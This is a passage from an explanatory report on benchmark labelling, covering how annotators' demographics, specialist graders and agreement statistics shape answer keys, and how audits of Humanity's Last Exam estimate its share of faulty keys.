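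In the fourth dataset, the only annotator characteristics with consistent effects were whether the annotator was happy to see a comment and whether they thought someone should remove it. Both questions are close to asking whether the comment is toxic, so the answers explain little about why people disagree.

Other researchers think combinations of traits are much more informative. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, trained models on eight or nine traits at once, including income and political ideology. On hate speech, F1 rose from 0.415 for a model given only the text to 0.725 for their best model with traits. One of their tests used the same toxicity data as the 2023 study that found no effect. They attribute that null result to the study's reliance on single traits and its separate component for each annotator.

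The improvement looks much smaller in the paper's additional results. The score of 0.415 came from one way of converting text into numbers. With two other common methods, BERT and RoBERTa, the text-only model reached 0.698 and 0.702, and adding the traits raised these scores by about 0.01. On toxicity, the gains with these two methods were 0.036 and 0.032. The text-only model was also at a disadvantage because it learned from majority labels, while the models with traits learned from individual ones.

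Zhang and Çöltekin kept the test comments out of the training data, but not the annotators. Nearly all of the 2,263 annotators in the hate-speech test also appeared in training, as did at least two thirds of those in the toxicity test. Many people have a unique combination of the eight or nine traits, so here too the larger gains might come from recognising individuals. A test on new annotators would show whether they do.

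These papers also disagree on which traits matter. Shetty and colleagues found that race and age mattered most. In Zhang and Çöltekin's analysis, education and political ideology ranked near the top and race near the bottom. In *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, an entry in a competition on predicting disagreement, combining traits helped across four tasks, but a single trait sometimes did best.

### How a small difference can change the answer key

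A group difference can be nearly useless for predicting individuals and still change the labels in a benchmark. Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size. Each person privately judges how offensive a comment is and labels it "offensive" if that judgment exceeds a certain level. Within each group, these judgments follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and group A's average is 0.3 higher than group B's. The gap between Black and White annotators in POPQUORN is about this large if ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of around one point.

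Each group's average differs from the overall average by 0.15, so the variance due to group membership is 0.15², or 0.0225. The variance within each group is 1. Group membership therefore explains 0.0225 / 1.0225, or about 2%, of the variation in how people see the comment.

Suppose the comment is borderline, so that the level at which people call it offensive lies midway between the two groups' averages. About 56% of group A are above that level, compared with 44% of group B. If the benchmark's makers asked everyone, the majority label would be "offensive" in group A and "not offensive" in group B.

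In practice they might ask five people and take the majority. For group A, the chance of at least three "offensive" votes is

10 × 0.56³ × 0.44² + 5 × 0.56⁴ × 0.44 + 0.56⁵ = 0.61.

For group B it is 0.39. On clearer comments, the same difference between the groups matters less.

| How far the comment is above the borderline | "Offensive" in group A | "Offensive" in group B | Majority of five from A | Majority of five from B |
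|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (borderline) | 56% | 44% | 61% | 39% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 74% | 64% | 89% | 74% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 95% | 91% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The number of labels that change depends on how many comments are close to the borderline. The sexism data allow a rough estimate. The standard deviation between tweets was 5.8 on the model's scale, compared with 3.0 between people's judgements of the same tweet. A group difference of 0.3 times the smaller standard deviation would explain only about 0.5% of the total variance in that dataset. But if the tweets follow a bell curve centred on the borderline, it would give the two groups different majority labels on about 6% of tweets, or more than 400 of the 6,920. This is enough to affect comparisons between models whose scores are a few points apart.

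A difference between groups is nearly impossible to see on a single comment with five annotators. Two panels of five would give the borderline comment different labels 52% of the time if they came from different groups, and 48% of the time if they came from the same group. With 101 annotators per panel, a panel from group A would label the comment "offensive" 89% of the time, and a panel from group B would do so 11% of the time. Larger panels make the answer key more stable, but also more dependent on which group the annotators came from.

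Real differences are probably less uniform than this. An average gap of 0.3 standard deviations could come from a gap of one standard deviation on comments that attack one of the groups and no gap on most other comments. On a borderline comment that attacks one group, 69% of one group and 31% of the other would say "offensive". Panels of five drawn from each group would label it offensive by majority vote 83% and 17% of the time.

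Evidence from predictive models fits this account. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, trained models on a large hate-speech dataset and tested them on new comments and new annotators. They scored how well the models ranked the labels, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking. Adding annotators' demographic traits raised the best model's score only from 87.1 to 87.4. The gains were concentrated on comments that divided annotators or that the text-only model was unsure about. On comments where everyone agreed, the traits could make predictions worse. Xu, Derricks and colleagues, in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, also report especially strong results on datasets with a lot of disagreement.

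### Averages and individuals

The positive and null results are therefore compatible. Pei and Jurgens estimated how far group averages differ, while Orlikowski and colleagues tested in both of their studies how well they could predict a person's labels. Inferring a person's labels from group averages is the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is also true of each member.

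In the example with groups A and B, guessing a person's label on the borderline comment from their group alone would be right 56% of the time, barely better than chance. A randomly chosen member of group A would find the comment more offensive than a randomly chosen member of group B only 58% of the time. A benchmark's makers would therefore need many annotators from each group, rather than one, to represent the two groups' views.

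Predicting a group's labels can still make sense, because averages over many people can be predictable even when individuals are not. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) model disagreement over toxicity labels both between and within groups. They report better group-level predictions using only annotators' group membership.

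### What else could explain the differences

Some group differences may come from how people use the rating scale. Black annotators in POPQUORN rated comments as more offensive than average, but they also rated emails as more polite than average. If they were only more sensitive to rudeness, their politeness ratings should have been lower. Black annotators also gave above-average ratings in a third dataset, on how intimate tweets are. A tendency to choose higher numbers would explain all three results. The tasks had different annotators and texts, so this isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason to include some plainly harmless items and check whether the groups differ on those too.

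Annotators can also interpret the same instructions differently. Pei and Jurgens asked annotators how offensive they thought a comment was. One person might give their own reaction, and another might estimate how most readers would react. If older annotators more often estimated other readers' reactions, part of any age difference in labels would come from how people read the question. Clearer instructions could remove that part without changing anyone's opinion of the comments.

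The effects of annotators' country and language are hard to separate. In the sexism data, 64% of the people who labelled Spanish tweets came from Spanish-speaking countries, but only 24% of those who labelled English tweets came from English-speaking ones. Annotators of English tweets may have missed more idioms and jokes. Mohammadi and colleagues assume the annotators were fluent, but acknowledge that familiarity with the culture may still have affected their labels.

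Ethnicity and region also overlap. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators of calling a tweet sexist, which they attribute to experience of discrimination. But they also estimate that annotators living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. Multiplying the two figures gives a Black annotator in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a White annotator in Europe. Whether Black annotators appear more or less sensitive to sexism therefore depends on where they live, and the figure for ethnicity alone would mislead anyone recruiting annotators in Africa.

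Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant effect of gender and note that the majority labels of men and women agreed on 74% of tweets. But each tweet had only six annotators, so each majority rests on a few people, and two small groups of the same gender would also disagree fairly often. Without knowing how often such same-gender groups agree, we can't tell from the 74% whether men and women label tweets similarly or differently.

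The way projects assign items to annotators can create false patterns. In the hate-speech data, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. They then found that comments with many of these features had happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate these comments as not hateful. Such accidents are hard to detect because none of the four datasets records which batch a comment belonged to.

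Recruitment is a related problem. A panel from an online work platform can match the population in age, sex and race, but a 65-year-old who does paid online surveys may not be typical of people aged 65. If one group were recruited on such a platform and another at a university, the groups would also differ in experience and pay. The best design gives the same items and instructions to several groups recruited in the same way. DICES-350 uses the same items and instructions across groups, but its 104 annotators include few people of any one combination of age and race.

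### Whose labels language models reproduce

Benchmark makers increasingly use language models as annotators. They then don't need to recruit people, but it is still unclear whose judgments the answer key reflects. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open models to rate offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, and compared the results with 43,402 ratings by 971 people, including those in POPQUORN.

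The researchers compared how ratings were spread over the five options instead of comparing averages. For example, four men and four women gave one comment the same average rating, but the men all chose moderate options while the women's ratings ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The similarity score is 1 when a model's spread of probabilities matches a group's spread of ratings exactly, and 0 when the two are at opposite ends of the scale.

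When not told whose view to take, all the instruction-tuned models were closer to White annotators' ratings than to those of Black or Asian annotators. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047, and closing it would require moving about 19% of a model's probability by one point on the scale. The models were also closest to people with college degrees, and equally close to men and women. Groups with fewer annotators have less reliable reference ratings, which can lower their scores. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalised the number of annotators in each group, the gaps shrank, but the order stayed the same for these models.

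*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that GPT-4o's and Claude's offensiveness ratings were further from those of older people, by 0.01 points for each year of age. The gap is therefore 0.4 points larger for a 65-year-old than for a 25-year-old, a difference that exceeds any of the racial gaps between people in the POPQUORN table.

Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling a model which group to represent often made its ratings match that group's less closely. On offensiveness, instruction-tuned models matched Black annotators less well when asked to answer as a Black person, by 0.074 on the similarity scale. For Black women the drop was 0.087. The models exaggerated a real difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above the overall average, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost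 exactly average, yet asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian annotators gave below-average ratings, but asking the models to answer as an Asian person raised theirs.

Earlier tests had mixed results. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), naming an ethnic group in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 predict Black annotators' offensiveness ratings but made no difference for GPT-4. Mohammadi and colleagues gave four models profiles that listed gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. GPT-4o's accuracy at labelling sexism fell by one point in English and rose by two in Spanish, while Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by six points in Spanish.

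Better models may not make demographic profiles more useful. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 models. Among the instruction-tuned ones, larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but across all 23, size was unrelated to whether a demographic profile helped. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so current frontier models could behave differently. Instruction tuning seems partly responsible when profiles fail to help, since they helped the untuned versions of the same models for every group.

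The labels in a benchmark labelled by a model therefore resemble those that younger, White, college-educated annotators would give. Using several models may not widen the range of views much, because the models share most of these tendencies. To learn how a particular group would label borderline items, benchmark makers still have to ask people from that group.

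## Studies of specialists as writers, labellers and checkers

Anyone can say whether a comment offends them, but benchmark makers usually hire specialists for diagnoses, contracts or chemistry problems, because outsiders may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Professional training changes how people label material and which questions they can write. But specialists often disagree, and when they agree, it may be because they learned the same habits.

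### Specialists and crowdworkers

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers rated the same material from four datasets on 21 components of empathy, and the crowdworkers' average ratings were higher on 18. This is probably because experts are trained in specific theories of empathic communication, while crowdworkers apply a looser idea of it. The crowdworkers' labels are therefore too generous for a benchmark meant to measure how well a model follows those theories, but they may be better than the experts' for one meant to measure whether people feel supported.

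Crowdworkers also did worse at applying researchers' categories to texts. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers labelled texts that human coders had already labelled for published papers. Language models agreed with the coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other, but the crowdworkers agreed with them less. The coders had presumably practised with the instructions, which may partly explain the crowdworkers' lower agreement.

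### Specialists and educated outsiders

Some questions are so hard that outsiders can't check them at all. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They produced each one in four steps:

1. A specialist who had or was pursuing a PhD wrote a question with four options.
2. A second specialist in the same field answered it and commented, and the writer could then revise it.
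3. A third specialist answered the revised question.
4. Three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it, with unrestricted web access.

According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists answered 65% of GPQA questions correctly and outsiders 34%, although the outsiders spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. The specialists' score rises to 74% if mistakes they later recognised themselves are discounted. Finding faulty answer keys also takes training. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) treats GPQA's keys as correct for its main comparison because non-specialists cannot reliably judge them.

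The same procedure narrowed what the benchmark measures. Its best-known part, the 198-question "Diamond" set, includes only questions that most of the outsiders got wrong and on which either both specialists agreed with the writer, or one did and the other admitted a clear mistake. This leaves out questions that specialists dispute and questions whose answers a clever outsider can look up. The remaining questions cover settled but obscure knowledge, which is only part of graduate-level science.

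A popular comparison between people and models is also misleading. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the experts' 65% and the outsiders' 34% alongside a top model score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, but those human figures come from the wider GPQA collection. On the Diamond questions, the outsiders could not have averaged more than one in three correct, because Rein and colleagues chose questions that most of the outsiders who tried them had got wrong.

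GPQA is now mainly of historical interest. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* described it as clearly saturated. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *GPQA Diamond* page, where the top two models score 95.45% and 95.20%, a difference equivalent to half a question.

Other comparisons with educated outsiders are harder to interpret. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has test-takers choose which of four responses best fits a fictional character. Three experts checked 176 questions. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 and two of the three did on the other 19, for an average of 96%. Four psychology undergraduates averaged 80.8% on another set of 150. But the undergraduates did not see the character's personality profile, and the experts may have. Adding the profile raised the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 77.7%, so access to it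 could account for most of the gap between experts and undergraduates.

### What an agreement rate measures

Physicians wrote and checked HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. There were 262 of them, from 60 countries, according to the literature survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). They wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good response should meet. To test the grading, 186 of them judged whether a given response met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these 60,896 judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Most of these cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

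The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs of graders who gave the same label, which was 78% here. Some of that would happen by chance. The physicians judged that a criterion was met 77% of the time, so two who labelled at random at that rate would agree on

0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646, or about 65% of cases.

Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

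kappa = (0.780 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.38.

This is much less impressive than 78%.

Correcting for chance can make agreement look poor when nearly all ratings are the same. Suppose two lawyers each approve 95% of a model's answers and agree on 92%. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.91 for the same data. *LP-Eval* (2026) uses AC1 for this reason and reports 0.96 for two legal annotators who gave mostly high ratings. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports at least 0.93 on a related statistic and warns that kappa is unstable on such data.

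These high values are good evidence that the graders rarely contradicted each other, but weak evidence that they can tell good answers from bad ones, because few of the answers were bad. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), the raters agreed most about four models whose behaviour hardly varied, yet a chance-corrected agreement statistic was negative for those models. Anyone ranking models needs to know both how often graders agree and how much the answers differ.

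For ratings on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation. Here it is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, with the rest coming from the graders. Several recent studies asked mental-health specialists about model responses:

- Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses on eight qualities.
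- For *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each transcript of simulated counselling in Japanese.
- Two experts rated emotional support for *What Users Cannot See* (2026).
- Experts chose between responses based on different principles of cognitive behavioural therapy for *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026).

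| Study | What the specialists judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm | Intraclass correlation .09 to .30 |
| *Distinct Profiles* | Four counselling skills | Intraclass correlation .20 to .26 |
| *Distinct Profiles* | A fifth skill, which requires a client who resists change | Intraclass correlation .03 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Whether a response soothes, reframes or endorses | Kappa .80, .69 and .40 |
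| *Where do LLMs Fall Short* | Which response is best | Kappa near 0 |

The .03 is probably due to the material, since the simulated clients hardly resisted. The other differences suggest that agreement depends at least as much on the question as on the specialists' training. Two experts can recognise a soothing response fairly consistently, but a panel may have no shared idea of which response is best.

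### How disagreement blurs the differences between models

GDPval, a benchmark of professional work by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, relies on specialists at every stage. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, based the tasks on their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks, extending coverage to 80 occupations.

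Graders rated the instructions for 89% of the tasks as well specified. Clear instructions make the tasks fairer, but they don't test whether a model can work out missing context, which is part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to do this.

A grader scores each comparison 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. It averaged 71% between human graders and 66% between an automated grader and a human one. Agreement was higher for weak models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to those models' work being easy to tell from a professional's. Part of the increase would occur by chance, because weak models rarely win. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who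 each picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time, ignoring ties.

A simple model shows how much grader disagreement matters. Suppose one of the two pieces of work is always truly better, and each grader independently identifies it with probability *p*. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71, so *p* = 0.82.

If a model's work is truly better on a share *w* of tasks, its expected win rate is

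0.82*w* + 0.18(1 − *w*) = 0.18 + 0.65*w*, after rounding.

A true difference of 10 points between two models therefore shrinks to 6.5. If both models win about half the time and one grader judges each task, the measured difference exceeds its 95% margin of error only after about 460 tasks. With perfect graders, it would take about 190. A majority of three graders would be right 92% of the time, and the 10-point difference would shrink only to 8.4.

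Graders' mistakes must be spread less evenly than this model assumes, because under it no win rate could fall below 18%, and GPT-4o's did. Graders evidently make fewer mistakes when one of the two pieces of work is poor, so most of their mistakes are on close comparisons, the kind that decide between two strong models.

For ratings, the gain from adding graders follows a standard formula. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has

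reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays. A single professor's marks had a reliability of .58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of .96, as the formula predicts. By the same formula, averaging nine of the counselling experts, whose individual reliability was .20 to .26, would give a reliability of .69 to .76.

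Lawyers' preferences between model outputs also become much clearer when pooled. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, used prompts to produce legal work at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged it. When they compared two outputs, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 judgements. If each judgement independently had a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, a majority of 17 would favour it about 93% of the time. The actual ranking from the pooled comparisons matched the intended order closely, with an average correlation of .91.

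When the lawyers instead scored outputs against a detailed rubric, the correlation was only .15. In about three quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric criteria, outputs from different levels got the same score. The rubrics apparently did not cover most of what distinguished the levels, even though a second set of legal experts had reviewed them.

### Different standards or a vague rubric

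Disagreement that remains after averaging is harder to deal with. Two psychiatrists may mark the same response differently because they belong to different schools of thought, specialties or countries and hold different standards, or because they share a standard but read a vague rubric differently. If their standards differ, an average mark may represent nobody's view, and the benchmark's makers should report each group's marks separately. If the rubric is vague, they should rewrite it.

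Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists held different standards. The three spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings before they began, but their agreement was still poor. They agreed least on whether a response made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 on this, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the strict rater wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the lenient one accepted a response that did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, one psychiatrist looked first for harm, another at whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third at whether the response paid attention to the user's culture.

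The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists had reasons for their marks, but the rubric may also have been vague. If it had specified whether the reminder was compulsory, their marks on this point could have converged even if they still disagreed about whether it *should* be compulsory. When graders agree more after a rubric is rewritten, this shows that they can follow a rule, but the rule may have imposed one school's view on the others.

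The study also has only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so differences between the ratings could come from the individuals rather than their outlooks. Its description of the strict rater as consistently worried about harm is uncertain because the scoring is inconsistent. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in the results, that rater's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the harm scales count as signs of great harm.

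Law offers better evidence that vague rules contribute to disagreement. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which agreement among three examiners, on a scale like kappa's, was .36 overall but .75 where the grading rule was explicit. In a German mock exam, markers without a marking scheme differed by 5.25 points on an 18-point scale, while another group with a scheme differed by 2.94. More structure does not always help. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), splitting answers into separate points improved lawyers' agreement about correctness by 11%, but agreement about relevance stayed low. Splitting up an answer doesn't settle what counts as relevant, which depends on the task.

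HealthBench allows a more direct test, because a separate group of physicians had classified its conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where medicine had no clear answer, about the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. This suggests that poorly specified cases cause more disagreement than competing schools of medical thought do, although the classification explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

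Differences in strictness also explain little. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in labels to differences between physicians, 15.8% to the criteria and 81.8% to disagreement about particular cases. The last figure is too high because their model has no term for response quality, so it also includes ordinary differences between good and bad responses. Given that 22% of pairs disagreed, case-specific disagreement should account for roughly 59% of the variation. That is still by far the largest part, and recruiting equally strict graders would hardly reduce it.

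They found no two medical fields with significantly different rates of disagreement, and no effect of judging cases in one's own field. These results can't show whether specialties hold different standards. A language model assigned the cases to fields, and they inferred each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged. They did not test whether, say, two cardiologists agree more often than a cardiologist and a psychiatrist. They also did not compare countries, though HealthBench drew on physicians from 60 countries.

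To test whether specialists disagree because their standards differ or because the rubric is vague, a study could have several specialists from each school or country grade the same answers before and after discussion. If standards differ, specialists from the same group should agree more than those from different groups, and discussion should not remove the difference. If the rubric is vague, disagreement should be similar within and between groups, and shrink once someone supplies the missing rule or fact. Some specialists should also grade the same answers twice, since a person's judgments can change. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

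### Agreement without validity

Specialists with the same training may agree because they reward the same irrelevant features, and the lawyers in JudgmentBench may have rewarded length in this way. The outputs intended to be better were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 new pairs in which the weaker output had been regenerated to be the longer one. They estimate that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference beyond chance. Some of this may be legitimate, since careful legal analysis takes space. But Nagl also cites studies in which law examiners gave higher marks for legal jargon and for legible handwriting, which has little to do with legal skill.

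One reply is that for licensed work, a benchmark should measure whether answers meet the profession's standard. Patients can't easily judge whether a dose is safe, and a benchmark of medical advice that ignored what doctors consider safe would measure something else. This argument is convincing where the profession has a settled standard and the benchmark specifies the country where that standard applies. It doesn't justify habits that the profession itself would reject, or show that doctors are the best judges of whether patients can understand the advice.

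If we accept the reply, it also counts against many answer keys, because a profession's standard may allow more than one answer. Nagl explains that German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. Answer keys based on a majority view can mark such a solution as wrong. In the Thai study, one examiner held a defensible minority view on a point the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 language models acting as judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority examiner's scores.

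Written criteria can also miss errors that a profession considers fatal. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a language model graded three model-written legal judgments using the official examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

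## Audits of answer keys

Specialists who write a benchmark sometimes get the answers wrong, and other specialists have to find the mistakes after release. Several teams have audited Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Estimates of the share of faulty items range from 15% to 73%, depending on the audit and how one interprets it.

### How HLE's makers chose the questions

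The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built HLE with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for a prize pool of $500,000, which paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

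Before any reviewer saw a question, the submission system gave it to several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, and compared their answers with the writer's key. A question that called for an exact answer passed only if no model matched the key, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model did, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed these in two rounds, but they did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

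*Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared with 3,000 questions. Scale Labs explains that the makers later removed those that models with web search could answer and replaced some of them from a backup pool, which left 2,500. Epoch AI describes them all as having "unambiguous, verifiable answers", which was the makers' aim.

### What the auditors counted

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published a large audit of Humanity's Last Exam. It covered the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse's own agent compared the answer keys with the scientific literature, and independent specialists also took part. Published research directly contradicted about 29% of the keys (±3.7 points) and supported about half. The verdict on the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation, so a stricter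 auditor could have reported a fault rate near 50%. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse had an interest in the result, because the audit showed its own product finding mistakes that human reviewers had missed. The method is also weaker on obscure subjects, where papers often contradict each other and one dissenting paper doesn't prove the key wrong.

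Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, had experts recheck its answers. They report that the experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if a single expert's dissent is enough to count as disagreement. HLE's makers had a reason to prefer a low figure, but they published the higher one too.

The rule for deciding when an item is wrong matters because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose three experts check each item, and each independently objects to 5% of the sound ones. At least one expert will object to about 14% of the sound items, but a majority will object to only 0.7%. Counting every objection therefore includes many reviewer mistakes, while requiring a majority misses errors that only one reviewer knew enough to see.

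Durham University physicists found errors in HLE while looking for sound physics questions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models find mistakes in reasoning. They reviewed 99 questions closely and found that 16 (16%) had keys that were incorrect or physically impossible. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 10% to 25%. Of the 90 questions meant for the main study, they dropped 11 during labelling, mostly because these were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer, and used corrected keys for 14 others, so 25 (28%) were unusable as released. Yeadon is also listed as an HLE contributor, but the team had less at stake in the error rate than the other auditors, since they mainly needed usable questions.

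The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined all 2,500 items in HLE. It passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The other 73% were not necessarily faulty, because an item passed only if there was positive evidence that its question and key were sound. Many of the revisions also changed only the rationale, the writer's explanation of the answer, which is not used in scoring.

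The auditors' training partly explains the 689 uncertain items. Zhai and colleagues recruited experts in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and repaired questions only in those fields. In engineering and the humanities, they could not determine whether the answer key was correct for roughly three quarters of the items that did not pass unchanged. A team with more historians or engineers would probably have confirmed some of these keys and rejected others.

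Their results do allow an estimate of what share of items had a fault that could affect scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 points on all items without images, and by 38.04 points on the ones whose question or key they had revised. Accuracy on the unrevised items could change only through random variation, so the revised items must make up about 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the items without images. The same calculation for the six other models in their results gives 24% to 29%.

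| Auditor | Items checked | Narrower count of faults | Broader count |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | 29% contradicted by research | About 50%, with those open to interpretation |
| HLE's makers | Biology, chemistry and health questions | 18% disputed by experts | 25%, if one dissenter is enough |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 in physics (90 for the broader count) | 16% with wrong keys | 28% corrected or dropped |
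| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | About 26% with a revised question or key (estimate for items without images) | 73% not passed unchanged |

Much of the disagreement between the audits therefore comes from their definitions. The makers' and physicists' broader counts and the HLE-Verified estimate are all between 25% and 28%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. The counts still cover different subjects and kinds of fault, and the HLE-Verified estimate includes repairs to notation that a strong model might not have needed.

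Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, and one of the models they tested was Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Their revision of the keys does not seem to have favoured it, since it gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9.0 for the seven models. The models' order stayed the same, except that the revision broke a tie between Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. In generalizability theory's terms, HLE's faulty items had caused mostly absolute error, which lowered every score, and little relative error.

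### How the filter collects wrong keys

A fifth of HLE's keys could be wrong even if its contributors were careful, because HLE accepts only questions that models fail. When a key is wrong and a model gives the true answer, the system records a failure and accepts the question.

Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models solve 70% of the sound questions and match a wrong key 2% of the time. Of every 1,000 submissions, 50 have wrong keys, and 49 of these are accepted. The other 950 are sound, and only the 285 that the models can't solve are accepted. Wrong keys make up 49 / 334, or 15%, of the accepted questions, three times their share of the submissions. If models solve 85% of sound questions, that figure rises to 26%.

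In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys at submission and *s* is the share of sound questions that models solve,

share of wrong keys after the filter = 0.98*e* / (0.98*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)).

| Sound questions that models solve | After the filter, from 1% wrong | From 5% wrong | From 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 9% | 18% |
| 70% | 3% | 15% | 27% |
| 85% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
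| 95% | 17% | 51% | 69% |

The problem gets worse as models improve. Models now solve nearly every question a specialist can think of, so a benchmark maker who applies the same rule today could end up with a set in which half the answer keys are wrong.

By HLE's own count, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts (19%) stumped the models, which suggests that its filter was severe. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys, the models solved about 86% of the sound questions, close to the 85% row. This estimate is rough, since some attempts may have been new versions of a question that the models had already solved.

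Human review came next and should have removed some of the errors. If reviewers were half as likely to approve a question with a wrong key as one with a correct key, they would have reduced the share of wrong keys from 26% to 15%. This is almost exactly the makers' overall rate of disagreement, but the match proves little because the inputs are assumptions. The calculation does show that an ordinary rate of mistakes, a strict filter and a quick review are enough to produce a rate like HLE's.

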